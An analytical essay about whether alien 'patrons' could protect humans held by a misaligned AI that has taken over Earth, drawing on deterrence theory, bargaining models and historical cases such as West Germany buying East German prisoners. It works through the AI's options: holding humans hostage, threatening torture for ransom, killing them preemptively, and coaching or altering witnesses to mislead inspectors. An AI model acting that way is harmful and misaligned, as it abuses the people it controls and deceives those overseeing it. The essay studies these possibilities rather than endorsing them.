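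*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of Millidge's physics, objects that a ship can brake without fuel by spreading a magnetic sail, which drags against the thin gas between galaxies. The rocket equation doesn't limit this kind of braking, but the sail gives off radiation as it slows the ship, so the defender would still detect the ship's approach.

Fuel also matters less for a very small ship. An AI settling an empty galaxy can send a tiny probe that builds everything else from local material. An invader can't count on doing this, because the defender already controls the material and will be looking for probes. Even if it could brake perfectly, the invader would arrive with very little and have nowhere safe to build more.

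### What survives the objections

The critique's main objection is that beams spread out as they travel. The radius of the spot is 1.22 times the wavelength times the distance, divided by the width of the mirror or array that sends the beam. At Andromeda's distance, a mirror 1,000 kilometers wide sending one-micron infrared light would make a spot about 29 million kilometers in radius, far too large for a precise weapon.

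The critique's own formula gives a width of about 100 million kilometers for an array aimed at a spot 300 kilometers in radius. That is two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and far less than the 100 billion kilometers the critique gives as a minimum. A Dyson sphere the size of Earth's orbit would be wide enough. So the weapon is much harder to build than Millidge suggests, but a civilization that can enclose stars could probably build it.

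The critique also denies that deflecting a projectile is easy. It estimates that deflecting a million-tonne projectile moving at 90% of light speed would take about 10^20 joules, more than a hundred times the energy released by the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded. But launching the projectile would take more than 10^26 joules, so the defender would still use only about a millionth as much energy as the attacker.

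The estimate gives the defender too much time. It allows 4,000 seconds, the time the projectile takes to cover a light-hour. If the defender first sees the projectile when it is a light-hour away, the light has already taken 3,600 seconds to arrive, so the defender has only 400 seconds to act. The defender would then have to push about ten times as hard, which is still very little compared with the launch.

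Some of the defenses look weaker. Millidge suggests sheltering behind a black hole, but according to the critique, the black hole's gravity can focus light on whatever is behind it. Scattered habitats can still dodge attacks, but scattering doesn't hide them, because a billion small habitats give off as much heat as a few large ones using the same energy.

The critique calls Millidge's argument circular because he assumes the two sides are equal. That seems too harsh, because equality alone doesn't favor defenders. Two equal sides could each destroy the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union could. But his conclusion does apply only to rough equals, though the critique accepts that defenders would probably win at these distances.

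A more basic objection is that some weapons might ruin territory without conquering it. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, a 2025 forum post, warns that self-replicating machines or vacuum decay could destroy a galaxy-spanning civilization. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at close to light speed and destroy everything it reached. If such weapons are possible, defence-dominance may not keep the peace. But they would be useless for a rescue because they would also kill the humans.

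### Fighting at a border

Two expanding powers might end up in neighboring star systems rather than in separate galaxies like Millidge's. If the systems were five light-years apart, an attacker's aim would be only ten years out of date when its beam arrived. A habitat that had changed its speed by one meter per second would be about 315,000 kilometers from where the attacker expected it, less than the distance from the Earth to the Moon. The attacker would have about a million places to try, compared with hundreds of millions of billions when firing at another galaxy. The target would have less than seven months' warning of a projectile traveling at 90% of light speed. Destroying things is also easier than building them, so even a small force near the border could do a lot of damage.

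Robin Hanson, in *An Alien War Nightmare* (2022), expects the side with more military resources near the fighting to win. If one power taxes its interior heavily and ships the proceeds to the border while its neighbor does not, its advantage might eventually be so obvious that the neighbor would flee or surrender without a fight. The border could then advance at around 2% of light speed. Hanson thinks this might let one civilization take over all its neighbor's territory in the roughly 100 billion years before the expansion of space cuts galaxy clusters off from one another.

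Hanson presents such a war as a nightmare that depends on several conditions. The powers have to plan for the very long term and be able to move military resources easily. Defenders can't have too large an advantage. Governments have to be strong enough to tax distant regions, but too weak to stop their own forces from running away. He worries most that fear of such a war would lead civilizations to waste much of what they own preparing for it.

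Even this nightmare would probably come too late for the humans on Earth. In the earlier example, the AI's frontier meets the patron half a billion light-years from Earth. At that distance, the expansion of space carries the frontier away from Earth at more than 3% of light speed, so an army advancing at 2% would never arrive. It could reach Earth only if it started within about a third of a billion light-years.

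Hanson's 2% is a guess based on the resources needed, and an army could move faster under the rocket equation. Even at a tenth of light speed, the trip would take about 6 billion years, and by then the Sun would have begun to swell into a red giant.

Hanson and Millidge can both be right, because a border can shift slightly even if neither side can take whole galaxies from the other. A patron might win some star systems from the AI, but it very probably could not fight its way to Earth.

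### What force could do for the humans

A patron could try to bypass the territory in between and send a fleet straight to Earth. At 90% of light speed, the trip would take more than 550 million years. The fleet would then have to brake in full view of the AI's defenses, find the people, load them onto ships and escape through the same defenses. The AI could prevent the rescue by killing the people first.

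An outside power could destroy the Earth much more easily than it could force a change there, because a planet can't dodge an attack. Wiblin warns that humans are extremely vulnerable as long as they live on a few objects with predictable orbits. If the AI leaves people on Earth while spreading its own industry among moving habitats, a patron's weapons would be more effective against the people it wanted to save than against the AI's industry.

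Moving the humans would not necessarily make them safer. If they lived in a few of the AI's billions of habitats, an attacker wouldn't know which ones to spare. People in shelters would need the AI's industry for air and heat, and uploads would run on its computers, which are an obvious target.

The AI could also use the humans as hostages. If it cared little about them, it would lose almost nothing by killing them, so the patron would have to take a threat to do so seriously. The more the patron cared about them, the more the AI could demand. The AI would have some reason not to kill them all, since it would then have no hostages left to bargain with, but it could kill some of them or start with copies.

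Stored records of people offer the best chance of a rescue by force. If the AI has sent copies of these records to its frontier, a patron might capture one by taking a single star system. The patron could then restore the people recorded in that copy, although this would not help those still on Earth. The AI could guard against such a capture by encrypting the records and keeping the key elsewhere.

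### Preventing abuse and stopping it

Threats might achieve more than fighting, because the patron wouldn't have to win a war. It would only have to be able to do the AI more harm than the AI gained by mistreating humans. Korhonen mentions a study of the United States and Russia that treated the ability to destroy any ten cities in retaliation as an adequate deterrent. Ten cities were a small part of what each country had, and the AI's gain from abusing humans would be a far smaller part of what it has.

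The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the term "compellence" in *Arms and Influence* (1966) and explained why compelling someone is usually harder than deterring them. To deter someone, you announce what you will do if they cross a line, and then wait. They comply by doing nothing, and can say that they never meant to cross it. To compel someone, you usually have to act first and keep up the pressure until they give in. You also have to set a deadline, because otherwise they can keep putting off compliance. When they do give in, others can see that they yielded to pressure.

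The patron must also make clear what concessions would end the threat. An AI told to treat humans better might reasonably wonder whether the patron would next demand their freedom, and then demand that it give up the solar system. If it expects the pressure to continue whatever it does, it has no reason to comply.

A patron that arrives a billion years after the takeover would mostly have to make the AI change how its humans already live, which is harder than deterring it from doing something new. Deterrence could still help stop the AI from killing the survivors or selling copies of them to someone who would torture the copies.

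Distance makes both war and deterrence harder. A message and its reply would take about a billion years to travel between the frontier and Earth, so the patron would have to keep its forces ready for at least that long before it could know whether its threat had worked. If humans died in the meantime, the patron would be punishing the AI's frontier for something that happened half a billion years earlier.

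The AI may not fully control its own territory. Hanson argues in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* that governments would find distant colonies very hard to control. One reader adds that a governor who waits generations for supplies has little reason to obey. If the part of the AI that holds Earth has become effectively independent, threats against the frontier won't change its behavior. But an AI that can copy itself exactly might control distant colonies much more easily than a human government could.

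In one respect, compellence might be easier here than between states. Governments usually resist because they care about what they are being told to give up. A misaligned AI might hardly care how its humans live, and treating them decently would take a tiny share of its resources. Its main reason to resist would be to avoid looking easy to coerce.

### Whether a patron would risk a war for strangers

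Schelling observed that hardly anyone doubts a country will fight for its own territory, but it has to work to convince others that it will fight for an ally. To make its promise to defend West Berlin believable, the United States kept a few thousand soldiers there during the Cold War. They couldn't have stopped a Soviet attack, but the United States would have found it very hard to stay out of a war that had killed them. A country can also stake its reputation on defending an ally, so that abandoning that ally would make its other allies doubt its promises.

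A patron could try something similar by stationing its own people, or copies of its own mind, among the humans. They would need hundreds of millions of years to reach Earth, and the AI would have to let them in. The patron could more easily stake its reputation. If it had promised many neighbors that it would protect makers subjugated by their own AIs, it would lose credibility with all of them by ignoring this case. But a patron that had never heard of humans before contact would not have promised to protect them in particular.

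If the powers can inspect each other's minds, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, a patron could remove most doubts about its threats by modifying itself so that it would retaliate and letting the AI check. However, the AI could modify itself never to give in to threats, and let the patron check. If both made these changes before they met, they might have locked themselves into a war that neither wanted.

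How much of this risk the patron will take depends on how much it cares about the humans. Suppose that each side owns a billion galaxies and would lose 1%, or 10 million, in a war. As in the earlier example, the patron would give up 1,000 galaxies to help the humans, and treating them well would take one galaxy's worth of the AI's resources. The patron should make a threat only if it thinks the chance of causing a war is below 1 in 10,000. The AI should give in if it thinks refusing carries more than a 1 in 10 million chance of war.

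So the threat could work even if the AI thought the patron was almost certainly bluffing. If the AI saw a 1 in 100,000 chance of war, it would lose 100 galaxies on average by refusing and only one by complying. But it would do better to refuse if it thought that giving in would encourage its neighbors to demand more than another 99 galaxies.

But with the same numbers, the patron could offer the AI two galaxies and leave it better off than before. A threat is better for the patron than this offer only if the chance of war is below 1 in 5 million. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of how an alien mind would respond. Wiblin likewise argues that attackers in general could often get what they want with far smaller losses by negotiating. Bargains over the border could also include better treatment for humans, without any threat of war.

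A threat might also frighten the AI into attacking first. Korhonen writes that in 1954 a US military study group presented President Eisenhower with a plan to provoke a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the American mainland. Korhonen argues that fear of retaliation is a major reason why no country has started such a war, and that it should restrain alien civilizations too, since an attacker could never be sure of destroying everything that might hit back. This fear makes a surprise attack by the AI less likely, but it also gives the AI a reason to doubt that the patron would ever attack.

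Nautilus notes in an article on Korhonen's work that neighboring civilizations might see an attack by the patron as aggression and join the battle against it. They might not believe that the patron was fighting for humans, or might not care. But allies could also make a patron's threat much stronger. Hanson points out that where three powers of equal strength meet, any two could gain by attacking the third together. If the AI were one of the three and the other two objected to how it treated its makers, it would have good reason to listen. The other two would also have a pretext for taking its territory.

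The patrons most likely to carry out a threat are those that don't weigh galaxies against lives in this way. Millidge's exception for ideological attackers would include a civilization that finds it intolerable for an AI to enslave its makers and will accept almost any loss to stop it. The AI would have to take that civilization seriously. But the civilization's principles might lead it to keep fighting after the war had become more dangerous to humans than the AI's rule.

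### If one side is much stronger

These limits would matter little to an outside power far stronger than the AI. Such a power could dictate terms, perhaps without fighting.

An outside power could have much better technology than the AI only if they meet while the AI is young. Hanson guesses that an expanding civilization gets close to the limits of technology within a few million years. If the AI takes five million years, and contact is equally likely at any time in the first billion years, there is a 0.5% chance that it meets someone before it catches up. Hanson and colleagues estimate that contact is 200 million years or more away, which would make the chance even smaller.

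A difference in size could last longer. If two powers expand at the same speed and one has been expanding for twice as long, the older one could hold eight times as much space. But most of its extra galaxies would be far from the border, and Hanson doubts that it could quickly move much of what they contain. Even if it could, an eightfold advantage would not be enough if attackers need a hundred times the resources of defenders.

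The other possibility is an old civilization close to Earth that has chosen not to expand. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson speculates that some civilizations develop strong central governments that ban settling other stars because they couldn't control the settlers. One that was millions of years ahead of Earth's AI could stop it soon after the takeover, while people were still alive and the distances were small. But it would be acting to prevent expansion, and it could enforce the same ban on humans afterward. If it had never expanded, it would also be at a great disadvantage against an AI that had already spread across many galaxies.

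Korhonen gives a reason to hope that a very powerful civilization would at least not be hostile. If it has nothing to fear from a weaker one, destroying it brings no safety, and one planet's resources are trivial to a civilization that can live anywhere in space. This argument is reassuring about deliberate extermination, but less so about a power that wants all the matter it can reach, because that power would treat the AI's territory and the humans in it as more material.

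Between equals, a power that doesn't care about humans has little reason to invade, so the humans stay under their own AI. If the outside power can conquer easily, what happens to the humans depends on its motives. In the earlier example, one civilization in ten cared about humans, so nine times out of ten the conqueror would not. It might take over the AI's captives, use them as specimens or clear them away. People living in misery might have little to lose by this, but people whom the AI had treated decently would be much safer if no outside power could defeat the AI.

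## How human treatment could enter a border bargain, and what standing humans would have

Two powers that meet at a frontier must settle who gets the space between them, even if neither can conquer the other. The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that under broad conditions there is a settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. His model was about states, but it can also show how humans might become part of such a settlement.

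### Why both sides would prefer a deal

Fearon starts from the fact that war uses up resources, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever border the fighting produced.

Suppose the winner of a war takes all the disputed territory. Let p be the first side's chance of winning, and let c₁ and c₂ be each side's losses from fighting, as shares of the territory's value. The first side expects p − c₁ from a war. The second expects 1 − p − c₂, so it would rather let the first side have any share below p + c₂ than fight. Both sides are therefore better off than in a war if the first side gets any share between p − c₁ and p + c₂.

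Suppose that Earth's AI and an outside power dispute a region worth 100. Each would have an even chance of winning a war, and war would leave each of them 10 worse off, whoever won. Each therefore expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so both should prefer any split that gives the outside power between 40 and 60 to war. The model doesn't determine which of these splits they will choose, but an even split is a convenient starting point.

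The result assumes that each side has a true probability of winning, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can divide what they are arguing about. An AI that values every galaxy equally meets the second assumption, because half the galaxies are worth as much to it as a coin flip for all of them. A large region of space is also easy to divide. Fearon thinks states can in principle settle even disputes over things that look indivisible by paying each other or by linking one issue to another. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. The treatment of humans could be one of the issues linked to a border settlement.

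### Adding the humans

Suppose the AI would lose 0.001 by treating its humans better, and the outside power values the improvement at 1. If 0.001 stands for one galaxy, these amounts match the earlier example, where the AI gave up one galaxy and the patron offered 1,000.

Any concession of territory between 0.001 and 1 benefits both sides. If the outside power gives the AI 0.5 from its half of the region, which is worth 50, it keeps 49.5 and gets a change it values at 1, for a total of 50.5. The AI gets 50.5, less the 0.001 it uses for the humans. Both do better than the 50 they would each get from an even split that ignored the humans.

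This deal doesn't require force, and two powers with no weapons could make it. The chance of victory and the losses from war affect where the border goes, but not whether the clause about humans is worth having. An outside power too weak to get more than 20 of the region could still give up 0.5 of that for better treatment of humans.

If the outside power values the humans at zero, it won't give up even 0.001 for them, so they get nothing. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compares the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth with $77 out of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to send $77 to anyone who asked, but he doesn't.

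An outside power that cares a lot about how humans are treated would be in a weak bargaining position. If it valued better treatment at 30, the AI could demand nearly 30, so the outside power has reason to pretend that it hardly cares. Fearon considers such concealment one of the two main reasons why rational states sometimes fight when a better deal is available. It could also prevent a deal about humans. Suppose the AI makes one final offer and knows only that the outside power's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The AI does best by asking for about 0.5. Half the time the outside power will refuse because it values better treatment at less than that, even though a smaller demand would nearly always have led to a deal that benefited both sides.

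Talking may not prevent missed deals. In Fearon's model of a final offer, the side making the demand ignores what the other side says about itself, because the other side would say whatever got it better terms. If the powers could inspect each other's minds, they would miss fewer deals, but the AI would also learn the most it could demand.

### Ransom

The AI could also win larger concessions by threatening to make the humans' lives worse. Suppose the outside power would concede up to 1 unit to turn neglect into decent treatment, but up to 3 if the alternative were torture. If the two sides split the gains from a deal evenly, the threat alone raises the concession from about 0.5 units to about 1.5.

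Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives a similar example about animals. Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. The essay adds that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of what they have to people who do make them. A patron that cared about humans would be an obvious target for threats to mistreat them.

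A threat to kill the humans can't get more out of a patron than the patron would give to keep them alive. An AI that wanted more would have to threaten something worse than death. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt expects that if anyone used the humans as a threat, the humans would probably end up worse off than dead. He includes the possibility that another power rewards the AI for carrying out the threat, so humans could suffer because of a quarrel between two outside powers. Humans could therefore be worse off with a sympathetic patron than if no outside power cared about them, because in that case nobody would have this reason to torment them.

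The usual defense against extortion is to refuse to give in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in encourages others to make threats too, and suggests this may be why people feel so strongly that they shouldn't. If the AI knows that a patron will never concede more because of a threat, it has nothing to gain by making one. But the AI might commit itself first to carrying out the threat, which would give the patron a reason to give in. According to the same essay, it is unclear who would win even if both sides could read each other's code and predict each other perfectly.

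Refusing to pay is more effective when backed by retaliation. In the essay's example, Alice can press a button that destroys $10,000 of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. If Bob is certain to respond by destroying $2,000 of hers, pressing the button would cost her $2,500 in total. A patron could similarly promise to punish any power that harms captives for ransom. Its neighbors might join in even if they didn't care about humans, because they could be extorted next.

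### Telling a ransom from a fair price

A patron that will pay for improvements in how humans are treated, but won't pay ransom, must be able to tell the two apart. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* discusses a case from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a slave owner who beats his slave every morning says he won't beat him tomorrow if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer when compared with what normally happens, but a threat when compared with what the owner ought to do.

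If Earth's AI has mistreated people for a million years and offers to stop in exchange for 0.5, a patron faces the same puzzle. If the patron judges the AI by what it ought to do, it will refuse the offer, and the humans will stay in misery. Judging by what normally happens would lead it to accept, but then any AI that expects such a patron has a reason to start mistreating its humans long before contact.

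It would be better to ask how the AI would have treated its humans if it had never expected anyone to offer it anything for treating them well. But nobody can observe that, and the AI might have killed them all. In that case, even keeping them alive in terrible conditions could count as a service. The two sides would also have reason to disagree about what was normal. *Extortion and trade negotiations* gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis, in which the Americans assumed there should be no nuclear missiles in Cuba, while the Soviets thought countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. Similarly, an AI could insist that humans would normally have been wiped out, while a patron could insist that they would normally have been free.

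A patron could avoid much of this argument by offering a low, fixed amount. Since the AI gives up only 0.001, it gains from anything above that. But the offer must also be large enough for the AI to keep humans alive before it knows whether anyone will come. In the earlier example, the AI saw a one-in-twenty chance of meeting a power that cared, so even a perfectly patient AI would have to expect at least 0.02 from such a power. Suppose the patron gives 0.03 for humans whom the AI has always treated well, less if the AI has abused them, and never more because of a threat. An AI that expected this would have a reason to look after its humans and no reason to hurt them.

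This is probably the best policy for a patron, but the AI has to guess it hundreds of millions of years in advance. The patron also has to find out how the AI has treated its humans. If the AI has abused them badly, the patron must either offer less than it takes to help them or abandon its policy.

### Terms that would last

No court could enforce a treaty between such powers, and Fearon's other main explanation for war is that the sides may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible. Such contracts would help a great deal, but one signed at the frontier would also have to bind whichever part of the AI controls Earth.

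The AI would gain only 0.001 by breaking a promise to treat humans well. If the patron would respond with a war that would lose the AI 10, a 1-in-10,000 chance of getting caught would be enough to deter it. That chance should be easy to achieve for people living near the frontier. But if people on Earth are so far away that no signal from them can ever reach the patron, the chance is zero and the threat would not deter the AI from mistreating them.

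The patron could also deliver its side of the bargain in installments, so that the AI always had something to lose. The AI can't seize an installment that the patron hasn't delivered yet. But if the patron had to wait a billion years for news from Earth before each installment, only an extremely patient AI would care about the next one.

A patron can avoid most of these difficulties by asking the AI to hand people over at the frontier. Once they are in the patron's territory, the AI can't go back on its promise. The same is true of records, except that the AI may secretly keep copies.

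The two powers could also set aside a region at the frontier where humans live and the patron's inspectors stay permanently. If the AI broke the terms, the patron could stop paying or take the region. But the AI might worry that the patron would use the region as a base for attack. Fearon explains that such territory is hard to trade, even when both sides would like a deal, because whoever receives it can use it to demand more. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad, because it feared he would use them to press for further concessions. The two countries went to war. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) likewise finds that bargaining can break down when power shifts quickly and substantially. The AI would be more likely to agree to a small region with nothing valuable nearby.

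None of these arrangements would help people still on Earth unless the AI brought them, or their descendants, to the frontier.

An outside power might refuse to negotiate with an AI that had betrayed its makers. Fearon, in *Fighting rather than bargaining*, notes that from January 1943 the Allies demanded unconditional surrender, largely because they didn't believe any deal with Hitler would be enforceable. But he points out that long conflicts between enemies who distrust each other often end in negotiated settlements. If the outside power can't conquer the AI, it will probably have to settle too.

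### What humans could offer

Humans would be a party to the deal in their own right only if they could withhold something that one of the powers wants.

Human knowledge and culture might interest an outside power, but the AI can sell these itself because it has the archives and can scan people's brains. The humans would be valuable goods with no say in the sale.

The AI wouldn't want to trade away humans who know its weaknesses. Suppose some humans know enough about the AI's design to raise the outside power's chance of winning a war from 50% to 55%. With their help, the outside power could expect 45 from a war instead of 40, and the range of possible borders would move from 40–60 to 45–65. The AI would expect to lose about 5 in the next border negotiation, so it would want at least 5 in return for these people. But if the outside power started with 50 and gave up 5 or more, it would have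 45 or less. It could then do at least as well by fighting, so the AI couldn't trust it to leave the border alone. The more useful humans are against the AI, the less likely it is to let them go. In practice, anything they once knew about its design would probably be useless after hundreds of millions of years.

Humans could also testify about how the AI had behaved. But an AI that controls the witnesses can coach them, alter their memories or release only those who like it. An outside power should give much more weight to what people say once they are out of the AI's reach.

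The economist Henry Thompson (2025) argues in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* that humans' labor could give them leverage. Even an AI with no concern for humans might not take everything they produce. If they can flee to a rival AI, taking too much would drive them away. If they can't flee but the AI is patient, it will leave them enough to keep them productive. Even if it has no long-term interest in them, they can threaten to produce only what they need to live on, so that it has to pay in advance for anything more.

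This reasoning is sound if the AI wants what humans produce. But an AI that runs the industry of a billion galaxies would lose almost nothing if they stopped working. A patron's payments could change that. If the AI receives 0.5 only when inspectors find its humans content, the humans can threaten that payment by telling the inspectors they are miserable. That would give them some power over the AI, provided that it couldn't rewire them to be cheerful.

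Humans could also claim territory, because they were on Earth first and the AI built everything it owns with resources it took from them. But an outside power that had taken its own galaxies from someone else would be unlikely to recognize the claim. The claim would appeal most to a power that wanted an excuse to take the AI's territory.

The most promising way for humans to become a party to the bargain is for the patron to refuse to sign anything until they agree to it. Their agreement would then be worth as much to the AI as whatever the patron is offering. But the agreement would have to be genuine. Kiener notes that coercion makes consent invalid, and that prisoners under the control of guards may feel unable to refuse anything. The patron would therefore need to get at least some humans away from the AI before asking them what they wanted.

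### Party, beneficiary, bargaining chip or pretext

Humans could appear in a treaty without having any say in it. The effect on them would depend on why the powers had mentioned them.

| Role of the humans | Why they are in the deal | Who can change the terms | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | The deal requires their agreement | The humans and both powers | The powers stop needing their agreement |
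| Beneficiary | The patron wants them to do well | Both powers | The patron drops the clause to get something it wants more |
| Bargaining chip | The AI can get something in return for them | Both powers | The AI threatens them to raise the price |
| Pretext | The outside power wants the AI's territory | The outside power | It loses interest in them once it has the territory |

The forum post on why an AI might preserve its progenitors is pessimistic about humans' place in a border bargain. It compares humans to honey bees, which have been useful to people in a few places but irrelevant to strategy. It also compares humans to the animals that states sometimes argue about. Australia, for example, has opposed Japanese whaling and objected to the treatment of its exported livestock in Indonesian slaughterhouses.

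The whales are beneficiaries with no say in what Australia asks for, and Australia could drop the subject if it wanted something else from Japan more. But the comparison is more hopeful than the one with bees, because a country went to some trouble to protect animals that could do nothing for it. Humans would have an advantage over whales, since they could explain what they wanted to anyone willing to listen.

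Humans might benefit even if an outside power demanded better treatment for them only as an excuse to attack. The AI could remove the excuse by giving up 0.001, far less than it would lose in a war. The outside power might then demand something the AI can't accept, but the humans would still be better off unless the AI withdrew the better treatment or a war followed.

### Humans as possible allies of a rival

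An AI that foresees all this might decide that its humans are dangerous. The same forum post warns that the AI could expect them to side with a rival civilization at first contact. The AI might kill them early, before they became harder to manage, even if they were unlikely to accomplish much.

As with killings during the takeover, even a tiny advantage from getting rid of humans could outweigh what the AI hopes to receive in return for sparing them. Living humans might put it at such a disadvantage by helping an enemy, or just by giving one an excuse to attack.

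The AI could also reduce this danger by keeping people far from the frontier, where they would be of no military use to anyone, or by storing them as records, which can't conspire. Suspicion would therefore make it more likely to keep records than living people, even if it still hoped to get something in return for them. Neither precaution would stop an outside power from using the humans as a pretext.

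Humans could make the AI more suspicious by openly hoping for rescue. If the proposed message to Andromeda included a plea for help, for example, it would be evidence that humans would welcome an invader. A message that asked aliens only to reward good treatment would be less provocative.

### Whether a protectorate would restore self-government

If the AI handed over its humans, the patron could settle them in a protectorate. The patron would defend them and handle their relations with other powers, while they ran their own internal affairs. This could be far better than life under the AI, but the patron would still decide how much they governed themselves.

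"The Tale of the Slave," from Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, describes a series of increasingly kind masters. The first beats his slave on a whim. A kinder one beats him only for breaking stated rules and gives him some free time. Another has a group of slaves and divides things fairly among them by need and merit. The slaves' lives improve at each step, but the master still makes the decisions. A patron that fed and protected humans, and consulted them about everything, could still be a master if it was free to stop consulting them.

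The humans would govern themselves more fully if they could refuse the patron's protection, change its terms or move elsewhere. A patron might grant much of this without giving up much, since a single star is a tiny fraction of what it owns and letting people write their own laws there would take nothing more. But it could be more reluctant to let them make treaties with its neighbors. Kiener describes an argument by the philosopher David Zimmerman that an offer can be coercive if the person making it also keeps the other from getting something better, as when an employer offers low wages while preventing a worker from finding another job. By that standard, a patron that offered protection but stopped humans from dealing with anyone else would be coercing them, however generous its terms.

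The hardest question is whether the patron would let humans build a superintelligence. Without one, humans would depend on the patron for their defense and couldn't check much of what it told them. But they would already have lost control of one AI, and the patron would have good reason to fear that they would lose control of another. The patron could offer them a superintelligence of its own design, but they would then have to trust the patron about what the machine was meant to do.

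A second patron might protect humans better than any promise from the first. As in Thompson's argument about rival AIs, a patron that wants to keep its humans has to treat them well if they can leave for a neighbor. This works only if both patrons want the humans and the first lets them leave.

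## What outside powers have done for subjugated people on Earth

There is no alien encounter to study, so the nearest evidence comes from governments on Earth, which have often had to decide whether to help people under another government's control. Their choices can show whether outsiders ever make sacrifices to help strangers, and on what terms, but not what an alien would want. The historians and political scientists who studied the five cases below weren't writing about aliens, so the comparisons with a patron at the frontier are inferences from their work.

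### West Germany's purchase of prisoners

From 1963 to 1989, West Germany bought political prisoners from communist East Germany. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer personally approved the first deal, according to *The price of freedom* (Fürstenau, 2012). East Germany released eight people on October 2, 1963, for 205,000 marks, or about 26,000 each. The two governments later agreed on a flat price of 40,000 marks per person, which rose to 90,000. Goethe-Institut's *Negotiations in the shadows* puts the total at 33,755 prisoners and 3.5 billion marks. West Germany paid in goods that were scarce in the East, such as fruit and machinery.

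The total is about 104,000 marks per prisoner, more than the highest flat price, so some of the money probably paid for something else. BBC's *East Germany's trade in human beings* quotes the historian Andreas Apelt, who says the same sum also covered 250,000 relatives. In 1975, West Germany spent a record of more than 100 million marks, according to The Berlin Wall's *Buying freedom*. That was about 0.01% of its national income, which was then roughly a trillion marks. It is a hundred times the share that the patron offered in the earlier example, which was 1,000 galaxies out of a billion.

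Prisoners could do little to influence the deal. Relatives or friends in the West hired lawyers, who put names on a list, and East Germany decided which prisoners to sell. In *Honecker Did Not Have Reunification in Mind* (Heims, 2009), Hans Otto Bräutigam, who headed West Germany's mission in East Berlin in the 1980s, said that nobody could leave without the approval of State Security, the East German secret police. Prisoners who didn't get onto the right list served their sentences and went back to life in East Germany.

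The historian Jan-Philipp Wölbern told the Goethe-Institut that West Germany bought prisoners' freedom for humanitarian reasons, while East Germany released them for material ones. When Bräutigam asked Egon Franke, the minister responsible, about the purchases, Franke answered vehemently that he had spent six years in prison and a concentration camp under the Nazis, and that nobody ransomed prisoners then. But West Germany would not give up everything for the prisoners. East Germany demanded in 1980 that it recognize a separate East German citizenship, which Bräutigam thought would have been a grave mistake. A patron might likewise readily give something it had plenty of, but refuse concessions that weakened its own claims.

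The danger was that East Germany would arrest more people in order to sell them. It wrote the laws that made leaving the country a crime, so it could produce more prisoners. In December 1986, the minister Heinrich Windelen announced that West Germany had ransomed a record 2,500 people the year before. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2,500 Political Prisoners Ransomed by W. Germany* (1986), he refused to reveal the price because he didn't want to encourage East Germany to "stock up".

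Windelen's answer is good evidence that his government took the danger seriously, but it doesn't prove that East Germany arrested anyone for the money. Sales could also have risen because more people were trying to leave. East Germans filed 16,000 applications for exit visas in 1975, more than in any earlier year. To settle the question, historians would have to know how many people East Germany would have jailed if nobody had paid for prisoners. A patron would have the same difficulty telling a ransom from a fair price.

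With a flat price per prisoner, East Germany couldn't earn more by treating a prisoner worse, but it could earn more by having more prisoners. If a patron paid an AI per person, the AI could likewise earn more by breeding people or copying records. The patron could avoid this by offering one sum for the whole population, whatever its size.

### The Helsinki agreement

On August 1, 1975, the leaders of 35 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and both German states, signed CSCE's *Final Act of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe* (1975) in Helsinki. The Soviet Union had long wanted the West to accept Europe's postwar frontiers. The Final Act endorsed those frontiers but also encouraged the free movement of people and ideas. Of the five cases, it most resembles a deal over borders that includes a clause about how one side treats its people.

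The Helsinki Final Act set out ten principles, including respect for human rights such as freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Another was non-intervention in internal affairs, which a government could cite whenever anyone complained about its human rights record. An AI could use a similar clause to keep a patron's inspectors out.

The Helsinki Final Act was a political declaration rather than a treaty, so no court could enforce it, and it set no penalties for breaking it. It committed the governments to keep reviewing how they carried it out, and they held periodic meetings until 1990. East Germany kept putting people on trial for political reasons after signing.

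Most of the pressure on Eastern European governments to honor the 1975 Helsinki Final Act came from their own citizens. Each government published the text at home, according to World History Commons, and people began petitioning for the rights it promised. Dissident movements grew, including Charter 77 in Czechoslovakia, which called on the government to honor its commitments. Their effect is hard to measure because the communist governments lasted another fourteen years and also had serious economic problems. East Germans filed a record number of exit applications in 1975, but this is weak evidence of the Act's influence because seven months of the year had passed before the signing.

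The West had accepted the frontiers at once, while the East was supposed to respect human rights for as long as the agreement lasted. A patron could grant its concessions in stages, and could also insist that the AI tell its humans what its agreement with the patron promises them. This would take the AI almost no effort, and inspectors could later ask people whether they had heard of the agreement. But humans under an AI might lack the influence of citizens in Eastern Europe, who could embarrass governments that needed their work and wanted to look legitimate.

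### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Britain abolished its own slave trade in 1807, then spent sixty years trying to end other countries' slave trades. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that from 1808 to 1867 Britain lost about 1.8% of its national income each year and about 5,000 lives in total, mainly to disease.

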